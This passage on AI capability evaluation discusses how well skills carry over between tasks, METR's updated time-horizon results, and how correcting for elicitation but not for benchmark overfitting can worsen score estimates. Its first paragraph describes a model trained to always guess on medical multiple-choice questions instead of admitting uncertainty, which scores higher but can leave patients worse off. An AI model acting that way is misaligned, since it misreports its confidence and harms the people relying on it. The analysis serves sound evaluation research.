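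Ability on such tasks may not carry over to others. Kapoor and colleagues describe agents that can sustain long coding projects but, when operating a computer by sight, can manage only tasks ten to a hundred times shorter. Training for a benchmark can even make a model less useful. A model that always guesses will score higher on multiple-choice medical questions than one that admits uncertainty, but a guess may leave a patient worse off.

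*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with tasks relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks requiring judgement than on coding. METR staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support the view that success on automatically graded tasks overstates wider ability. But they are also lower bounds on what models can do, since a better set-up might have produced a useful evaluation.

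When both kinds of error are present, correcting only one can make the score less accurate. Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark with the ordinary set-up and would score 75% with the strong one. On new tasks that are equally hard but unlike its training data, it scores 50% with the strong set-up. Correcting for elicitation moves the estimate from 10 points too high to 25 points too high. If the model instead scores 70% on the new tasks, the same correction reduces the error from 10 points to 5.

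The benchmark scores are identical in the two cases, so an evaluator can't tell from them whether the original 60% was too high or too low. To find out, the evaluator has to run the strong set-up on new tasks that developers have not trained on. Matching the new tasks to the old ones in difficulty is hard, but the time skilled people need for each gives a rough comparison.
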